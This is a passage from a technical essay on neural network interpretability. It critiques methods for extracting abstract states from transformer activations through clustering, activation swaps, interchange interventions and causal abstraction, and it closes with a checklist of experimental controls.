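P(ab | u) = p(a | h) p(b | q(h, a)),

and longer continuations add one factor per token. The full proof works backward from the end of the sequence and needs only one-step predictions, so d > 1 just gives the network more to learn from.

The table compares Manhattan taxi models trained with different objectives. Effective rank is roughly the number of directions in which the activations vary. The last column gives the share of routes that were valid when random legal turns replaced 75% of the model's moves.

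| Training objective | Same continuation after equivalent routes | Effective rank | Valid routes | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 65% | 160.1 | 97.0% | 85% |
| Eight tokens ahead | 64% | 57.7 | 98.1% | 95% |
| Next token and activations | 71% | 52.7 | 98.7% | 95% |

Predicting eight tokens ahead reduced the rank almost as much as the new method and handled detours equally well, but it did not make the representations of equivalent routes more similar. A model can therefore use fewer directions without merging equivalent routes. The new method improved compression only slightly.

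The gain was larger on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines a few given numbers to reach a target number. Accuracy rose from 33.1% to 54.8% with one-step predictions and to 58.7% with eight steps. Predicting eight tokens ahead without the new loss again came close, at 57.3%. On ordinary text, a model with 1.3 billion parameters gained only 0.4 percentage points on average across several benchmarks and became slightly worse at next-token prediction.

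The network q may be more useful for extracting automata than the transformer, because it is a recurrent network with an explicit transition function, so the extraction methods for recurrent networks apply to it directly. Teoh and colleagues also trained a two-layer transformer on 12-token sequences from the 60-state permutation task described earlier. The transformer failed on longer sequences, but q, running alone from the transformer's first activation, was still more than 95% accurate at 36 tokens.

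### Clusters or a continuum

Whether to expect clusters depends first on the process. A DFA, a street map and RRXOR each have finitely many classes of equivalent histories, so a network could represent each class in its own small region of activation space. The beliefs for Mess3 form a fractal with infinitely many points, and the normal distributions form a continuous curve. To predict well in these two cases, a network has to represent graded differences between histories.

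A finite automaton can still approximate a continuous process that forgets its past. Suppose one observer of Mess3 with x = 0.15 is certain that the process is in A's hidden state, and another is certain that it is in B's. After both see three C's, their beliefs are about (0.15, 0.11, 0.74) and (0.11, 0.15, 0.74). An automaton that remembers only the last few symbols would therefore predict almost as well as an observer with exact beliefs.

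A recurrent network that must stay accurate on long, noisy strings has to keep its abstract states in separate regions, as Casey's theorem shows. A transformer can attend to the original tokens, so its accuracy depends less on gathering equivalent histories into tight clusters. For a task with finitely many classes, I expect a transformer's activations to form groups in the directions that later computation uses, while still varying in other directions. The belief probes don't test this, because a linear map can discard any amount of variation within a group.

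Clusters can also be too coarse. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) describes a task in which the correct belief has five possible values. After the attention layer, the belief direction distinguished only three, for positive, negative and balanced evidence. Clustering activations along this direction would merge histories with different correct beliefs. As in RRXOR, other layers or directions might preserve the missing distinctions, so the right number of clusters at one layer or along one direction doesn't have to match the number of causal states.

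A clustering algorithm will divide even a smooth curve into as many clusters as the researcher requests. A better approach, suggested by Blair and Pollack's test for recurrent networks, is to repeat the extraction at finer resolutions and on longer histories. If the process and the network both have finitely many abstract states, the minimized automaton should stop growing. For Mess3, it should keep growing as the resolution increases.

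## Testing abstract states by swapping activations

Swapping activations tests whether a network treats the activations in a group alike, which clustering alone cannot show. A researcher takes an activation from one run, the donor, and puts it into another run, the recipient. If the two runs' inputs up to that point lead to the same abstract state, the recipient's outputs should stay nearly the same for every continuation of the input. Otherwise, they should change to what the automaton predicts for the donor's abstract state.

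The test needs both kinds of swap because, if the network ignores the swapped activation, no swap will change the output and every pair of histories will seem to share an abstract state.

Swapping a recurrent network's whole activation proves little, as noted earlier, but in a transformer the recipient's earlier positions keep their own keys and values. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) therefore swaps activations in transformers to test whether one activation is a complete summary of the history. If the transformer's later behavior follows the donor, the activation contained everything relevant. If it continues as before, the transformer was relying on earlier positions. In a two-layer transformer, the place to swap is the output of the first layer, since no attention layer reads the output of the second.

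### Interchange interventions

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu et al., 2021) uses such swaps in a general method for comparing a network with an algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network.

Geiger and colleagues give the example of a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that it computes the sum of the first two at some location and then adds the third. On the input (1, 2, 3), the network outputs 6. The researcher runs it on (1, 2, 3) again, but replaces the activation at that location with the one from a run on (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention. An output of 12 would show that later computation uses the activation, which a successful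 probe does not show.

The method was applied to two networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, in a dataset full of words like "every", "no" and "not". A BERT model with 88% accuracy partly matched the algorithm that had generated the labels, but an LSTM with 46% accuracy did not.

For an extracted automaton, the variable is the current abstract state. Suppose the recipient has read 1011, the donor has read 11, and the next symbol is 1. The parity machine is in Odd after 1011 and in Even after 11. Without a swap, the next output should be 0, because the machine moves from Odd to Even. After a swap it should be 1, because the machine moves from Even to Odd. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops the general theory and includes merging a variable's values among the steps that turn a network into a simpler algorithm. Treating many activations as one abstract state is such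 a merger.

The variable may be spread over many numbers in the activation. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduces distributed alignment search, which trains a rotation of the activation space, swaps a few of the rotated coordinates, and rotates the result back. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that give the predicted output. Training adjusts the rotation to maximize this accuracy, so a high accuracy could come partly from the training of the rotation and not only from the network.

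### Maps that are too flexible

The definition of causal abstraction allows maps other than rotations, including nonlinear ones. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be any invertible function, almost any network passes the test for almost any algorithm that solves the same task.

The proof mainly assumes that different inputs give different activations in every layer, which the injectivity theorem makes plausible for transformers. A flexible enough map can then identify the whole input from an activation and make each swap produce an activation that leads to the output the algorithm predicts. This is the causal version of the earlier problem with elaborate decoders. The proof also assumes that the network solves the task, that every layer can produce every output, that the inputs are countable, and that the network has enough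 layers and neurons to match the algorithm's steps.

The experiments also succeeded on networks that could not do the task, a case the theorem does not cover. In one task, a model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and it has to name the recipient, Juana. Flexible maps reached 100% interchange accuracy even on language models with random weights. Linear maps scored nearly perfectly only on the trained model, and their scores roughly tracked its ability at the task during training.

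This is a good reason to restrict the maps, but it doesn't prove that networks store their variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known nonlinear causal variables in pretrained large language models, but it cites small recurrent networks that use clearly nonlinear variables to repeat sequences.

### False positives from linear maps

Linear maps can also find variables that a network doesn't use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens when one direction in the activations separates the inputs and an unrelated direction controls the output.

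Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is −1 for sentences about a man and 1 for sentences about a woman, and it has no effect on the rest of the network. The second is normally 0, but the network would output *are* instead of *is* if it rose above 0.5. The activations for the two kinds of sentence are therefore (−1, 0) and (1, 0).

We now swap only the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1). The two activations differ by (2, 0), and the component of this difference along the diagonal is (1, 1). The swap therefore moves the activation for the man from (−1, 0) to (0, 1), and the network chooses *are*. The network doesn't use the subject's gender to choose between singular and plural, but this result makes it look as if it does.

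Sutter and colleagues found this false variable in a language model with a billion parameters. They used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations, but rotations had much weaker effects.

They found a more worrying case in Llama 3.1 8B, because researchers had seriously proposed the algorithm being tested. When adding 27 and 64, the model might store whether to carry a one. Replacing this variable with its value from 18 + 11, which needs no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. A linear map produced such changes reliably, but it used two dimensions of the activation space. Problems with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal of this plane, and moving along the other diagonal changed the answer by ten. Removing both dimensions lowered the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't normally use them, but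 not proof, because networks can compensate for missing parts.

The activation (0, 1) in the example above also never occurs in an ordinary run. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that three common methods, including distributed alignment search, often create such unnatural activations. For example, if a cluster is a disc of radius r, taking one coordinate from each of two points on its edge can give a point outside the disc, 1.41r from the center. The swap does no harm if the difference doesn't affect later computation, but otherwise it may trigger behavior that the network never normally shows.

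Swapping in a whole activation from a real run avoids creating an unnatural activation at the swapped position. In a transformer, however, that activation and the recipient run's activations at earlier positions can still form a combination that never occurs naturally.

### Markovian Circuit Tracing

*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested clusters of transformer activations on sequences from a known hidden Markov model with four hidden states and six symbols. Versions of the model had the same transition probabilities but differed in how clearly the symbols revealed the hidden state. The first hidden state emits its most likely symbol 78% of the time in the easy version, 45% in the medium version, and 24% in the hard version.

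X trained five two-layer transformers on each version. All 15 came within about 0.02 nats per symbol of the best possible predictor. X then grouped the activations into four clusters with k-means and matched each cluster to a hidden state, using the true labels. On new sequences, X counted how often each cluster followed another and compared these frequencies T̂ with the true transition probabilities T. The error for hidden state i is the Kullback-Leibler divergence

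Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ ln(Tᵢⱼ / T̂ᵢⱼ),

and the table gives the average over the four hidden states. Random labels, which make all four next clusters about equally likely, provide a scale.

| Version | Trained | Untrained | Shuffled labels | Random labels | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 | 0.359 | 0.117 |
| Medium | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 | 0.359 | 0.258 |
| Hard | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 | 0.359 | 0.416 |

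In the easy version, the trained transformer did clearly better than shuffled labels. An untrained transformer did almost as well, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant. The hidden state can usually be inferred from the latest symbol in this version, and even random weights preserve information about that symbol. Kolen's untrained recurrent networks formed clusters for a similar reason. Only the medium version showed a benefit from training, and in the hard version the clusters were no better than random labels. Results declined in the same way from easy to hard with a second set of transition probabilities.

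The warning was even clearer for the beliefs about the hidden state, which a linear probe could read about as well from untrained activations as from trained ones. On the trained activations, its R² was 0.925 in the easy version and 0.777 in the hard one.

Clustering sparse autoencoder (SAE) features instead of activations did not help in any version. X trained only one SAE design, for two epochs, so this result is weak evidence about SAEs in general.

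X next swapped activations with donors from the same cluster or a different one. The first two columns of figures show how much each kind of swap changed the network's next-symbol probabilities. For the other three columns, X replaced an activation with a cluster's average and measured how far the network's prediction was from the symbol probabilities of the intended hidden state. X calls this state forcing.

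| Version | Same-cluster swap | Different-cluster swap | No forcing | Correct average | Wrong average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.009 | 0.236 | 0.785 | 0.323 | 0.938 |
| Medium | 0.007 | 0.080 | 0.385 | 0.188 | 0.394 |
| Hard | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.039 | 0.022 | 0.023 |

In the easy version, a donor from a different cluster changed the output 27 times as much as one from the same cluster. The ratio was 11 in the medium version and 3 in the hard one, where both changes were tiny. The results of forcing were similar, and in the hard version the wrong average worked as well as the correct one.

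These swaps are a weaker test than they appear to be. X took the activations from a point labeled resid_post_1, which under the usual numbering from zero is the output of the second and last layer. A swap there gives the recipient the donor's next-symbol prediction, so comparing the network's predictions after pairs of histories would produce the same figures without any swap. For an ideal predictor of these sources, the next-symbol probabilities determine the belief, so comparing them loses little. For a process like RRXOR, the comparison would fail to distinguish histories that lead to the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for later ones. Swapping the first layer's output and letting the sequence continue would be a stronger test.

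### Hidden states are not classes of histories

Markovian Circuit Tracing compares clusters with the source's hidden states. These are not classes of equivalent histories, because the same history can leave the source in different hidden states on different occasions. No network can therefore assign histories to hidden states without error. Even with the exact probabilities, the best guess is right only 56% of the time in the easy version, 52% in the medium and 38% in the hard. Always guessing the most common hidden state is right about 37% of the time.

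The transformers had almost no information about the hidden state to represent, so their poor results in the hard version are not evidence that they failed to merge equivalent histories. Whether two histories are equivalent depends on the belief about the hidden state, which takes far more than four values, so four clusters can only approximate it. Clustering the exact beliefs in the same way would show how much of the transition error is unavoidable. A direct test of merging would swap activations between histories with nearly equal beliefs, regardless of the hidden state.

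X doesn't claim to have found literal discrete states and considers a smoother representation more likely in the hard version. By contrast, Tamkin and colleagues built discrete codes into the network before swapping them.

### Forked futures

In *Hidden APIs in Language Models*, Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026) compare activations by how a language model responds to later requests, so their test is much closer to continuation equivalence. They record an activation h after a prefix and only then choose an operation k, such as a question to answer or an update to carry out. They call these possible continuations "forked futures".

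For example, suppose two prefixes each describe two registers. The first register contains 3 in both prefixes, but the second register differs. If asked for the first register, the model should answer 3 in both cases. A request to copy the second register into the first and then report the first is a distinguishing continuation, because the model should give a different answer for each prefix.

Let σₖ(h) be the model's probabilities for its response to operation k. The distance between activations h and h′ is

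FSD(h, h′) = average over k of JS(σₖ(h), σₖ(h′)).

FSD stands for future-signature distortion, and JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For distributions P and Q with average M = (P + Q)/2,

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M),

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. In terms of L*, each activation has a row of responses and each operation is a column.

Ma and colleagues compressed each activation into a code of 64 numbers, reconstructed the activation from the code, and measured the FSD between the original and the reconstruction. They compared four ways to organize the code. "Shared" uses one code for all operations, "Local" uses a separate code for each operation, "Mixture" combines shared and separate codes, and "Distributed" uses many components without a central code. They did not use the FSD to build a finite list of states.

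They scored each by description length, where lower is better. A model trained on the earlier blocks of data predicts the responses in the next block, and the score is the sum of the prediction errors plus a penalty for complexity.

| Organization | Qwen2.5-1.5B: length | Qwen2.5-1.5B: mean FSD | Llama-3-8B: length | Llama-3-8B: mean FSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 1.292 | 0.341 | 1.187 | 0.328 |
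| Local | 1.508 | 0.343 | 1.481 | 0.331 |
| Mixture | 1.672 | 0.349 | 1.594 | 0.336 |
| Distributed | 1.981 | 0.352 | 1.863 | 0.339 |

Shared had the shortest description on both models, by 0.216 and 0.294 nats. All four were almost equally accurate, so the argument for Shared is that it is simpler. It is hard to tell how much of its lead comes from the complexity penalties. At the stated rate of 0.02 per number, a code of 64 numbers would add 1.28, which is more than Shared's total on Llama, so the published totals must use scaled penalties.

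Next, they transplanted a donor's code into a recipient while keeping the rest of the recipient's activation. With the Shared code, the model gave the answer expected from the donor in 91% of cases and preserved unrelated facts about the recipient in 88%. The figures for Local were 72% and 75%. A combined score, which also penalized copying irrelevant content from the donor, was 0.88 for donors from the same type of task, 0.78 for another type and 0.53 for random donors. Blocking the network paths through the code removed 75% of the effect, while blocking similar control paths removed 15%.

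### Is a distortion of 0.34 small?

The maximum Jensen-Shannon divergence is ln 2 (about 0.693) with natural logarithms and 1 with base 2. Ma and colleagues give description lengths in nats, which suggests that they also used natural logarithms for the divergence. A mean of 0.341 would then be 49% of the maximum. With base 2, it would be 34%.

The divergence between two distributions is at most its maximum possible value times the share of probability on which they differ. The output distributions from the original activation and its reconstruction must therefore differ, on average, on at least 49% of the probability if the divergence uses natural logarithms, or 34% if it uses base 2. If the model was originally certain of an answer, a divergence of 0.34 with natural logarithms means that it gives this answer a probability of only 30% when it runs on the reconstruction.

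An FSD of about 0.34 is a large distortion for a reconstruction meant to preserve future behavior. Ma and colleagues show that the four organizations are equivalent within a margin of 0.02, but this only means that they are about equally inaccurate. The natural baseline is the mean FSD between randomly chosen prefixes. If that were also about 0.34, the reconstruction would be no closer to the original than an unrelated activation.

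The transplant results look much better, perhaps because a transplant keeps the rest of the recipient's activation and scoring is based on particular answers rather than all probabilities. These results are better evidence that the model can use the code than that the code sufficiently summarizes the history.

The method also had trouble distinguishing Local transformers from Shared ones, which is the distinction that matters most. Ma and colleagues built 16 small transformers with known organizations, four of each kind, and the method identified 14 correctly. Both errors involved Local transformers, one of which it mistook for Shared. Local is also the closest competitor in the real models. One false Shared result among the 12 transformers of other kinds is a rate of 8.3%, above the target of 5%. Twelve cases are far too few to establish a rate below 5% anyway, because a method with a true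 error rate of 20% would make no errors in 12 cases about 7% of the time.

### What a fixed set of operations misses

Each task type had 16 training operations and four test operations, along with new combinations of two or three steps. The Shared code also did better than Local on task types absent from training, with a mean FSD of 0.387 compared with 0.429. These tests make it less likely that the code merely fits the training operations.

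Swap tests cannot establish that two prefixes are equivalent, because they cover only a finite set of continuations. If no tested operation reads the second register, two prefixes that differ only in that register will have the same responses. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a new operation can split any of their groups.

Averaging can also hide a difference between histories. Suppose two activations give identical responses to 19 operations and completely different responses to the twentieth. The twentieth operation proves the histories inequivalent, but their FSD is only 0.693/20, or about 0.035, which is a tenth of the distortion the reconstructions already have. The largest divergence over all operations would be more informative than the mean for deciding whether to merge two histories.

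### Controls for a claim about abstract states

No single experiment here combines all the checks that a claim about abstract states needs:

1. Fit the clusters and any map on some histories and test them on others, preferably with unfamiliar symbols. The flexible maps in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* failed on names that were not in their training data.
2. Repeat the whole procedure on an untrained network, with shuffled labels, and on the last few symbols alone. Only an advantage over all three suggests that training created the abstract states.
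3. Put an activation back into its own run and check that nothing changes. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) does this, and also picks pairs of inputs that differ in one earlier symbol but have the same current symbol and continuation.
4. Compare swaps within an abstract state, between abstract states and between random histories. The random swaps show how large a change has to be to matter.
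5. Check the new output against the automaton's prediction. Damage to the network can also change the output, so *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), which swaps activations in transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly, looks for the specific result that the swap should produce.
6. Let the run continue after the swap, and include continuations that should distinguish the abstract states. In the aaa language, a swap between the empty history and the history a should not affect the verdict until the network has read two more a's.
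7. Use activations from real runs where possible. After any other edit, measure how far the result is from natural activations.
8. Compare a swap along a learned direction with a swap of the whole activation, which involves no training. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) argues that training objectives can inflate the effects of learned directions. Removing the direction should also impair the network's normal performance, unless another part compensates.
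9. In a transformer, try several layers and positions.
10. Repeat the extraction with new random seeds, longer histories and different numbers of clusters.
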